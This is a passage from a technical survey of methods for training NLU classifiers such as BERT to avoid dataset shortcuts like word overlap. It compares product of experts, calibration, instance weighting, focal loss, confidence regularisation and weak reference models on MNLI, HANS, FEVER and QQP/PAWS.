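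The other result explains why an overconfident bias-only model also lowers accuracy on ID data. The main model departs from the best ID prediction exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than its true probability given all features. For example, if a pair is entailed with probability 0.95 and the bias-only model gives 0.97, dividing the true probability of each label by its bias-only probability leaves "not entailment" ahead, and the main model predicts it.

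In their measurements, the overlap model for MNLI was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. Training a bias-only model on the same instances it later scores is a likely source of overconfidence, which is why Clark and colleagues advise keeping the model simple enough not to overfit.

Xiong and colleagues add a calibration stage between the two training stages and compare two standard techniques. Temperature scaling divides all scores by one number, which makes the model more or less confident without changing its predicted labels. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities and can change the labels. With PoE and BERT, the results were as follows (accuracy in percent; the MNLI and HANS columns use the overlap model, and the last column uses a claim-only model):

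| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 61.2 | 56.5 |
| PoE | 82.8 | 68.1 | 62.0 |
| PoE, temperature scaling | 83.9 | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| PoE, Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 | 70.7 | 65.9 |

Calibration recovers almost all of the in-distribution accuracy lost on MNLI, as the theory predicts for an overconfident model. The evidence that it improves out-of-distribution accuracy is weaker than it appears in the table. Dirichlet calibration also raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so its 2.6-point gain on HANS may come partly from a better bias-only model. Temperature scaling changes only the model's confidence, not its predicted labels, and it gains one point on HANS, with a standard deviation of about three.

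Calibrating the hypothesis-only model, whose calibration error was already small, made almost no difference on the classifier-based hard split of MNLI (79.4% before, 79.4 to 79.6% after). With calibration, the learned-mixin fell from 65.5% to about 63% on HANS. This does not contradict the theorems, because the learned-mixin's gate changes what the ideal bias-only model would be. In image classification, the effect of calibration was inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less open to dispute than entailment labels, which would raise the threshold below which calibration errors do little harm.

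## Instance weights and softened targets

A product of experts uses the probabilities that the bias-only model gives to all of an instance's labels. Simpler methods use only bᵢ, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of instance i (0.9 for the entailed pairs in the running example and 0.1 for the others). A developer can use bᵢ to delete instances, weight them, or soften the labels the main model learns from.

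### Deleting instances

Deletion keeps an instance only if the bias-only model gets it wrong:

wᵢ = 0 if the bias-only model's most probable label is yᵢ, otherwise wᵢ = 1

In the running example, only the 100 non-entailed pairs remain. Overlap now perfectly predicts "not entailment", so the main model learns the shortcut in reverse. He et al. got nearly this result when they deleted every MNLI pair that their handcrafted model classified correctly. On the three parts of HANS, BERT's F1 scores were 66.0 to 67.3 for non-entailed pairs and 4.7 to 10.0 for entailed ones. A model that always answers "not entailed" would score 66.7 and 0. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%.

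Using the hypothesis-only model to choose which instances to delete did less harm. MNLI accuracy was 65.5%, and the F1 score for non-entailed pairs on the constituent part of HANS was 72.2, far above the 40.8 of DRiFt with the same bias-only model. DRiFt is equivalent to deletion when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1 on some instances and gives all labels equal probability on the rest, but real bias-only models rarely meet this condition.

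### Weighting the loss

Clark and colleagues used a softer rule as a baseline. With pᵢ for the main model's probability of the correct label, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ) log pᵢ

The 900 entailed pairs get a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 a weight of 0.9. While the main model is undecided, the pulls on the overlap feature are:

- towards "entailment": 900 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 45
- against it: 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45

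The entailed and non-entailed pairs cancel out, as they do under PoE. With two labels and a calibrated bias-only model, this happens for any proportion q of entailed pairs, because the total weights of the two groups are proportional to q(1 − q) and (1 − q)q, which are equal.

The price is a smaller effective sample, which statisticians estimate as

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = (90 + 90)² / (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81) = 32,400 / 90 = 360

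A weighted average over the 1,000 pairs is about as noisy as a plain average over 360. Half of the total weight is on 100 pairs, so a few wrong labels among them can badly distort the average. Deleting the other 900 pairs would leave an effective sample of 100.

On HANS, weighting did better than the more elaborate methods of Clark and colleagues. With weighting, BERT reached 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for PoE, and its MNLI accuracy was only 0.7 points below ERM's. Clark and colleagues speculate that the ensemble methods add to the already large variation between runs. Elsewhere weighting made little difference compared with ERM, gaining 0.9 points on VQA-CP and losing 1.0 on Adversarial SQuAD.

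One of their synthetic datasets shows how weighting can fail. They prefixed each MNLI hypothesis with a token that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so the token nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every pair, so the weights were almost all the same. On test data with random tokens, weighting reached 70.4% accuracy, slightly above ERM's 68.1%, while PoE reached 77.3%. PoE can use the low probability of the excluded label, which a single weight per instance can't express. Clark and colleagues add that weighting always needs at least a few instances without the shortcut.

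### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add an exponent γ, which sets how sharply the weights fall:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ)^γ log pᵢ

With γ = 0 this is ERM, and with γ = 1 it is the loss above. The default is γ = 2, which is too high for the running example. The weights become 0.01 and 0.81, the effective sample size shrinks to 123, and a main model that can use only overlap ends up giving entailment a probability of 0.1. A value above 1 makes more sense when the bias-only model is underconfident or gives only a moderate probability even to instances that follow the shortcut.

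On HANS, the default γ gave 69.3% accuracy, three points more than PoE, with almost the same accuracy on MNLI (84.0%). Setting γ = 3 gave the best HANS accuracy, 72.0%, but that value was chosen on the test set, and MNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%.

The loss in in-distribution accuracy depends on the main model. On SNLI, BERT lost 1.0 point and gained 2.5 points on the hard split. InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder, fell from 84.2% to 73.5% in-distribution and gained 4.1 points on the hard split. PoE gave InferSent a slightly larger gain on the hard split and left its in-distribution accuracy at 80.4%. Increasing γ lowered InferSent's in-distribution accuracy and, over a wide range of values, raised its accuracy on the hard split.

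Focal loss originally computed its weights, (1 − pᵢ)^γ, from the model being trained, so they changed as the model learned. *PriFT* (2026) studies the same kind of feedback in a generative fine-tuning method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. This favours likely tokens, the reverse of what debiasing weights do. The weights drifted quickly at the start of training and reinforced the model's existing preferences. Weights from a frozen pretrained model worked better, but much of the benefit disappeared when that model had first been fine-tuned on only 2,000 instances. A bias-only model also benefits from being frozen, but it is useful only because it learned the shortcut in training.

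### Why in-distribution accuracy falls

A shortcut helps predict the label as long as the data come from the same source as the training set. A model that ignores it will therefore lose some in-distribution accuracy wherever the genuine features leave the answer in doubt, whatever the training method. Another part of the loss comes from the weak gradient on bias-aligned instances and can be avoided.

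Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, attribute the lost ID accuracy to the missing gradient. They examined a PoE model trained not to rely on word overlap and found that most of its lost accuracy came from instances the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only predictions back at test time restored ID accuracy but also brought back the failures on HANS. The recovery doesn't prove their explanation, because PoE trains the two models to be accurate together on ID data, so the combined accuracy would recover even if the main model had learned everything it could from the genuine features.

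### Confidence regularisation

The alternative proposed by Utama and colleagues keeps every instance at full weight and changes the target instead. It uses a bias-only model and a second reference model, the teacher:

1. Train the teacher on D with ERM and record its probability tᵢ(k) for each label k.
2. Train the bias-only model and record bᵢ.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities: sᵢ(k) = tᵢ(k)^(1 − bᵢ) / Σⱼ tᵢ(j)^(1 − bᵢ).
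4. Train the main model on the flattened probabilities: L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢ(k) log pᵢ(k).

If bᵢ is 0, the teacher's prediction is unchanged. As bᵢ approaches 1, all labels become equally probable. The method has no settings to tune, which helps when there is no OOD validation data. But it needs a teacher that is already trained, so a developer can't easily train everything at once, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out.

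Suppose the teacher in the running example has fitted the training set and gives every correct label a probability of 0.98. The target is 0.60 for "entailment" on an entailed pair, with bᵢ = 0.9, and 0.97 for "not entailment" on a non-entailed pair, with bᵢ = 0.1. The main model still learns that the 900 pairs are entailed, but with little confidence. The first pulls on overlap are about 86 from the entailed pairs and 47 from the non-entailed pairs. A model that uses only overlap settles at a 0.54 probability of entailment, compared with 0.9 under ERM.

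The correct label affects the target only through bᵢ. If the teacher follows the shortcut on a bias-conflicting pair and assigns "entailment" a probability of 0.9, the target for "entailment" is still 0.88, and the main model learns the teacher's mistake. The method therefore relies on a teacher that has fitted most of the conflicting instances, even if only by memorising them.

Utama and colleagues used BERT-base for both the teacher and the main model, and gave all the debiasing methods the same bias-only models. They trained on MNLI, on FEVER, and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The OOD test for QQP was PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but mostly differ in meaning. The figures are accuracies in percent. Most are averages of five runs, but each MNLI figure comes from the single model with the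 median OOD result.

| Shortcut countered | Test data | ERM | PoE | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 84.6 | 83.0 | slight drop | 84.7 |
| | HANS | 61.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI | 84.6 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 84.1 |
| | MNLI hard | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| Claim only | FEVER | 85.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| | FEVER-Symmetric | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
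| Word overlap | QQP, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| | QQP, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| | PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
| | PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 19.8 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from HANS, where it matched PoE without losing accuracy on MNLI. On the hard split and on FEVER-Symmetric, it kept more ID accuracy than PoE but gained less OOD accuracy, so the trade-off between them remained. A weighting scheme by Schuster and colleagues, which balances how often short phrases in the claims occur with each label, did about as well on FEVER, scoring 85.5% on ordinary data and 61.7% on the symmetric set.

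Confidence regularisation did poorly on QQP. If duplicates and non-duplicates count equally, it gained about 2 points on PAWS and lost 2 on QQP, while PoE gained about 7 on PAWS and lost 3 on QQP. Utama and colleagues trace this to the training data. The overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI, so the method heavily flattened over half of the QQP targets. When they added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training set, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ERM.

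Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without a bias-only model, raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, so part of the full method's gain does not come from correcting for the shortcut. Weighting instances by the flattened probability of the correct label gave 65.3%, and the full method gave 69.1%. The full method also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for PoE.

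### Why weights can lose their effect

Weights affect which instances a model gets wrong when it can't fit them all, but a large network can. Once the main model gives every correct label in the running example a probability near 1, every gradient is close to zero, so multiplying it by 0.1 or 0.9 makes hardly any difference.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with the more extreme weights this took over 100 epochs, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

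The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains this. When a model gets an instance right by a wide margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). A weight w makes it

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

which is the loss of an unweighted instance with a margin smaller by log w. For w = 9 the difference is 2.2. If the model can separate the training data, the margins keep growing, and a fixed difference of 2.2 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account. A linear classifier ends up with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, offer a simple way to see why weights can't move it: a weight of 9 amounts to nine copies of a point, and copies don't change where the points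 are.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to weights that change during training. In the simplest case, a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than instances, every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every choice of weights leads to the same model. They prove nearly the same result for very wide networks. Penalising large changes to the parameters (L2 regularisation) helps only if the penalty is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. If the training loss still falls below ε, predictions differ from those of ERM by at most the order of √ε.

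These theorems don't cover deletion, because they require every weight to stay above zero. Byrd and Lipton found that removing instances changed the predictions, while weighting them did not. PoE should be vulnerable because it adds log b to the main model's scores, and Wang and colleagues note that such additive corrections fade in the same way. Confidence regularisation should be less vulnerable, because a main model that fits its targets perfectly still gives the entailed pairs in the running example a probability of only 0.60.

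Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss rather than to the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as w/m for an instance with weight w and margin m. A weight of 9 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by nine, however large the margin becomes. On image data, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

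### Early stopping and regularisation

The simplest reply to the objection is to stop training before the model has fitted everything. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this with group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever labelled group has the highest loss. For BERT on the MNLI negation groups, worst-group accuracy after full training was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ERM. With early stopping, it was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ERM, and average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. So weights can make a large difference in fine-tuning of normal length, at least when they come from known groups instead of a bias-only model's guesses. A strong L2 penalty worked well for image networks but did not help BERT. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 restored some of the weights' effect in their image networks, but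 dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit with a small solvable model of unequal classes. If the common classes are R times larger than the rare ones, ERM learns to tell the common ones apart about √R times sooner. Suitable weights make the model learn all the distinctions at the same speed, but the final model is the same with or without them. The analysis concerns rare classes, and applying it to shortcuts takes an extra step because bias-conflicting instances can be rare within a common class.

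Long training can also do harm. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments until it almost completely fitted the data, giving more weight to toxic comments, the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without weights. They suspect that the model memorised the few heavily weighted comments. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Deleting comments from the larger class also avoided the collapse, but on Waterbirds deletion lowered worst-group accuracy because it removed scarce photographs of land birds over water.

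Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution and cite benchmark studies in which weighting methods did not clearly beat ERM even with early stopping. It also makes the effective strength of a weight depend on the number of epochs, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that number in a principled way. One way to avoid the problem is to retrain only the last layer, which may have fewer parameters than there are training instances and so can't fit them all. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to set the weights in that case.

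## Unnamed shortcuts: deliberately weak reference models

Researchers may not know enough about the shortcut in a new dataset to build a bias-only model. From 2020 on, several groups therefore used a deliberately weak reference model that receives the full input. They assumed that such a model learns shortcuts first, so its mistakes fall mainly on the bias-conflicting instances.

### When the shortcut comes first

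A shortcut that is right on most instances still has to be easier to learn than the genuine feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in an idealised network, which learns the shortcut faster at the start of training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the genuine feature, and α is the share of instances on which the shortcut gives the right label. With α = 0.9, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.8, which equals the 400-to-500 ratio of the first pulls on overlap and actual entailment in the running example. The shortcut must then be more than 1.25 times as strong as the genuine feature.

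A shortcut that the model learns first also slows its learning of the genuine feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate that a learned shortcut multiplies the gradient on the genuine feature by 4α(1 − α). This factor is 0.36 in the running example, the same reduction as under PoE. For a while, the model has learned the shortcut and little else, which is what a developer wants from a reference model.

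### A small training sample

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the premise by planting a shortcut, a number placed before the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs. The number encoded the correct label in a fixed share of those pairs, between 60% and 90%, and a wrong label in the rest. Early in fine-tuning, BERT correctly classified nearly every pair whose number matched the correct label and misclassified nearly every pair whose number did not. This pattern was clearer when the number had been more reliable in training. A planted number is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be, so the test shows only that the premise can hold.

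Simply stopping early did not produce a useful reference model. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, the model gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a guess. In a product of experts, such a model has almost no effect. Three passes through 2,000 pairs produced a much more confident model that still relied on the planted number. The full procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the main model (BERT-base) on a small random sample, such as 2,000 MNLI pairs for three epochs or 500 QQP pairs for four.
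2. Record its probabilities for the training instances outside the sample.
3. Train a new BERT-base with instance weights, PoE or confidence regularisation, using these probabilities in place of those of a bias-only model.

Utama and colleagues chose the reference model's sample size and number of epochs without OOD data. They looked for a model that classified 60 to 70% of the unseen training instances correctly and assigned a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. Such a model is badly overconfident by design, so the main model may learn the reverse of the shortcut.

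Their annealing mechanism reduces the risk somewhat. It raises the reference model's probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescales them to sum to 1. By the end of training, a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 becomes 0.85 against 0.15. If the power fell to 0, the last steps of training would be ordinary ERM. In tests on QQP and PAWS, a final power of 0.6 still gave a reasonable compromise, but with a final power of 0 the main model was no more robust than with ERM, so it can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

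With PoE and no annealing, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.5%, about what Clark and colleagues had achieved in 2019 with handcrafted overlap features. But MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, over two points below the handcrafted version. On QQP, the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 for a model that targeted overlap. This is probably because the general reference model solves more of the training instances, so the main model learns less from them.

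A general reference model might make up for this disadvantage by helping on datasets with other shortcuts. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other NLI datasets. The average gain over ERM was 1.1 points with the general reference model and 0.4 with the overlap model, which lowered accuracy on two of the four. These results favour the general model, but the differences are small.

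### A small network

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limited the reference model's size instead of its training data. They used TinyBERT, which has two layers and 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the BERT-base main model. They trained it on all of MNLI for three epochs, froze it and then trained the main model with PoE.

TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs, so it answered "entailment" almost every time. It had learned the overlap rule as thoroughly as a model built to use that rule.

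Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It predicted "entailment" for another 51%, and most of these shared at least five words between premise and hypothesis. In one such pair, the premise is that conservatives concede the need for some safety net, and the hypothesis is that Democrats do.

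TinyBERT thus learned both known shortcuts without anyone specifying them. The analysis is less informative about unknown shortcuts because its categories came from earlier research, although the researchers also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction. The analysis also leaves out the pairs that TinyBERT got right with high confidence. PoE reduces the main model's gradient on those pairs whether TinyBERT relied on a shortcut or on the sentences' meaning.

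PoE raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4% and lowered it on the entailed half from 98.1% to 81.1%. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Modarressi and colleagues obtained similar results for PoE with a small general model. PoE did not improve accuracy on the hard split of MNLI (76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ERM).

To recover some of the lost ID accuracy, Sanh and colleagues added part of the ordinary loss:

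L = L_PoE + 0.3 L_CE

In the running example, if the reference model gives every pair a 0.9 probability of entailment, the PoE term pulls equally in both directions. The ordinary term adds 0.3 × 450 = 135 towards "entailment" and 0.3 × 50 = 15 against it. With the combined loss, a main model that can use only overlap therefore settles at a probability of about 0.71, between the 0.5 of pure PoE and the 0.9 of ERM, so it still learns part of the shortcut.

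The results on MNLI fit this. Accuracy recovered to 83.3%, but accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell back to 41.4%. The average over both halves hardly changed, from 68.8% to 67.9%, because accuracy on the entailed half recovered to 94.5%.

The added term also improved OOD results on other data. On the SQuAD reading test, pure PoE lowered F1 from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised the Adversarial SQuAD score only from 54.0 to 54.9, while the combined loss scored 86.5 and 56.8. Among models trained on SNLI, PoE raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set of varied linguistic phenomena and from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard part of SNLI. The combined loss scored 53.3% on the diagnostic set and 82.0% on the hard part of SNLI. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model sometimes learns useful things that the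 main model should keep.

### How weak the reference model should be

To test how much the reference model's size matters, Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with BERT models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the reference model grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. Beyond a certain size, its MNLI accuracy fell steeply. With the largest reference model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI examples.

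An accuracy of 28% is below chance on a task with three labels, so this main model had learned to avoid correct answers. A larger reference model gets most training pairs right with high confidence, and PoE leaves almost no gradient on them. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the few pairs that the reference model gets confidently wrong, where the main model reduces the loss by opposing it. The problem is probably worse because the reference model scores the pairs it was trained on and may have memorised some of them. Utama and colleagues avoid this by scoring unseen pairs.

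Accuracy on only one half of HANS can be misleading. In this experiment, the model that scored best on the non-entailed pairs averaged 50% over both halves, no better than chance. Its ID accuracy would have revealed the failure, so a developer can rule out a reference model that is far too strong without any OOD data. Finding the best size without OOD data is harder, because over part of the range HANS accuracy rises as MNLI accuracy falls. A reference model can also be too weak to help, as Du and colleagues found.

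### Training a small and a large model together

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) first trained a smaller model, froze it and used it in a product of experts. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. They concluded that their smaller models learned far more than the shortcuts when trained alone. Unlike TinyBERT, these models were chosen to perform well by themselves, so the failure is consistent with the capacity study.

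Their alternative is to train both models at once and let the training process divide the work. The loss is

L = L_ensemble + 0.2 L_small

The ensemble multiplies together the two models' predictions for each label and that label's overall frequency. Both models could learn a simple pattern, but the second term rewards the small model for learning it. Only the large model can represent complex patterns well, so it should be the one to learn them. At test time, the developer uses the large model alone.

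This division may be incomplete, so Clark and colleagues also push the two models towards independence given the label. For each training batch, they refit the last layer of each model so that the model alone predicts the label as well as possible, and then multiply the two models' predictions. If both models contain the same clue, the product counts it twice and becomes overconfident. This raises the loss, so training tends to remove the clue from one of the models. The refitting made BERT training take about 1.3 times as long.

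For MNLI, the small model was a network that matches the words of the two sentences without regard to their order. Over ten runs, the mixed-capacity ensemble raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard split, but lowered it from 84.3% to 83.3% on ordinary MNLI data. Using a bias-only model that saw just the hypothesis instead gave 62.2% on HANS, 79.8% on the hard split and 76.9% on ordinary data. The ensemble corrected moderately well for two shortcuts, while the bias-only model corrected mainly for the one it targeted.

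The independence step added little on HANS, where accuracy without it was 64.3%. It helped much more on VQA-CP, the set of questions about images, where accuracy was 57.7% with ERM, 59.1% with the method without the step, and 68.4% with the step included. On an animal recognition task, it slightly lowered accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds.

The method depends on the difference in size. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models, the results were often worse than with ERM, and the model they meant to discard was often as accurate on ID data as the one they kept. They chose the weight of 0.2 using OOD validation data, although the same value worked on every task.

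Some simple patterns are legitimate. A question that starts with "How many" calls for a number, whatever the image shows, and the small model is likely to learn this. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues therefore also used the small model at test time to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability. The large model then chose among the rest. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1% instead of 68.4%.

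### One expert per label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a reference model should not have to choose among all the labels. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a model that becomes less confident in "contradiction" must become more confident in another label. In their measurements, models trained to separate one label from the rest became confident on bias-aligned instances sooner than ordinary classifiers did, and improved on bias-conflicting instances later.

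Their method adds a stage between the reference model and the main model:

1. Train a BERT-tiny classifier with 4 million parameters on the full task, and record its probability q for the correct label of each instance.
2. For each label, train another BERT-tiny, the "bias expert", to separate that label from the rest. Weight instances with the expert's own label by q^0.2 and all others by (1 − q)^0.2.
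3. Turn the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities with a softmax, and train BERT-base with the combined loss of Sanh and colleagues.

An entailed pair that follows the shortcut (q = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.98 in training the entailment expert, and one that goes against it (q = 0.1) gets 0.63. The order is reversed for the other labels so that the expert does not learn their shortcuts, such as treating a negation as evidence against entailment. The drawback is that non-entailed pairs with high overlap also get a weight of 0.98, and these pairs train the expert not to rely on overlap.

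The main model reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. Removing the weights lowered HANS accuracy to 70.0%, and replacing the experts with three ordinary classifiers lowered it to 68.5%. Part of the gain comes from training the experts longer. With experts trained for 10,000 steps, the model reached 71.0% on HANS and 83.3% on MNLI, and with 2,000 steps it reached 68.0% and 83.8%. The 10,000-step version is the fairest comparison with Sanh and colleagues because its MNLI accuracy is the same as theirs. It scores about three points higher on HANS.

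Other details mattered as much as the main idea. HANS accuracy fell to 69.4% without a correction for the imbalance between one label and the rest, and to 69.6% when softplus replaced the softmax in the last step. Jeon and colleagues report these comparisons on HANS itself and don't mention using separate data to make these choices. The method also needs another expert for each label, which adds little computation for three labels but a lot for hundreds.

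The table gives accuracies in percent for all four approaches, with the change from each study's ERM baseline in brackets. The MNLI figure for Clark and colleagues comes from the test data in genres that do not occur in training.

| Study | Reference model | Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | BERT-base, 2,000 instances | PoE | 80.7 (−3.8) | 68.5 (+7.0) |
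| | | PoE, annealed | 81.9 (−2.6) | 66.8 (+5.3) |
| | | Instance weights, annealed | 82.3 (−2.2) | 69.7 (+8.2) |
| | | Confidence regularisation, annealed | 84.3 (−0.2) | 67.1 (+5.6) |
| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT, 4 million parameters | PoE | 81.4 (−3.2) | 68.8 (+6.3) |
| | | PoE and cross-entropy | 83.3 (−1.2) | 67.9 (+5.5) |
| Clark and colleagues | Word-matching network | Joint training | 83.3 (−1.0) | 64.4 (+3.4) |
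| Jeon and colleagues | Three experts, 4 million parameters each | PoE and cross-entropy | 82.7 (−1.8) | 72.6 (+10.2) |

All four approaches improve on ERM, but their ranking is uncertain. Sanh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8 points for their combined loss on the non-entailed half of HANS, or about 4 points on the whole test.

### Shortcuts that are hard to learn

The overlap rule is very easy to learn, so success on HANS is weak evidence that the premise holds in general. Qiu and colleagues built datasets of bit strings in which they could set the difficulty of the shortcut and of the genuine feature. In one kind, each feature is a parity, the product of several bits with values of +1 or −1, and a parity of more bits is harder to learn. With 4 bits in the shortcut and 10 in the genuine feature, the network learned the shortcut long before the genuine feature. Existing methods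 could then use an early-stopped network to find most of the bias-conflicting instances.

A second kind uses staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length, so a network can learn them step by step. With 10 bits in the shortcut, 14 in the genuine feature and 60,000 training instances, the network learned both at the same time. The methods then selected instances that matched the bias-conflicting ones poorly. The number of instances in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, stayed below 0.5 no matter when training stopped. Giving the selected instances more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with pictures that combined a cat or dog, the genuine feature, with a car or truck, the shortcut.

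Clark and colleagues anticipated this objection and expected complex shortcuts to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. The bit-string experiments only partly support this. Harder shortcuts delayed learning of the genuine feature less, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the genuine feature slowed learning considerably, and with limited data the slower learning lowered final accuracy. Some shortcuts are therefore easy enough to do harm but too hard for a weak model to isolate.

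### Genuine features that are easy to learn

The premise can also fail when the genuine feature is too easy. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily a model can extract a feature by the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values, given the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits.

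They trained a small network on 200,000 number sequences in which the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the genuine feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, about 200 counterexamples were enough to bring the error to zero. When the genuine feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which takes more than a thousand times as many bits, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it. The relative ease of detecting the two features also helped predict which one fine-tuned language models used.

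When the genuine feature is that easy to learn, a weak reference model learns it too and gets the bias-conflicting instances right. Its mistakes then no longer reveal the shortcut, and PoE discourages the main model from using the genuine feature. Pretraining makes this more likely because it makes many genuine features easier to extract. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained image models relied little on the shortcut at any point in training, while models trained from scratch relied on it heavily. Using a copy of the main model as the reference model, as Utama and colleagues do, is therefore riskier with a strong pretrained model than it was with BERT.

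### Several shortcuts at once

A dataset usually contains more than one shortcut, and a weak model can learn several. Utama and colleagues trained ten reference models on different samples of 2,000 MNLI pairs, then compared their accuracy on pairs that a simple bias model could solve with their accuracy on pairs it could not. For word overlap, accuracy was 79 to 85% on the solvable pairs and 56 to 59% on the others. For hypothesis-only shortcuts, the ranges were 72 to 77% and 48 to 50%. One run learned nothing and guessed at random, but such failures are rare and easy to notice, and the run can be repeated.

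The reference models clearly used both shortcuts, but the lower figures are still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Where one shortcut failed, the models often predicted the right label by using another shortcut or partly using the sentences' meaning. A single probability per instance doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, a pair that contradicts the overlap rule can still get little weight because a negation reveals its label, and the main model then learns little from a useful counterexample.

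*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) partly separates them. Its method, Spare, clusters a network's outputs early in training and gives small clusters more weight when sampling. Spare can handle several shortcuts, but its clusters still depend on the shortcuts dominating the early output, so it also fails on the hard shortcuts of Qiu and colleagues.

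### When the two models prefer different features

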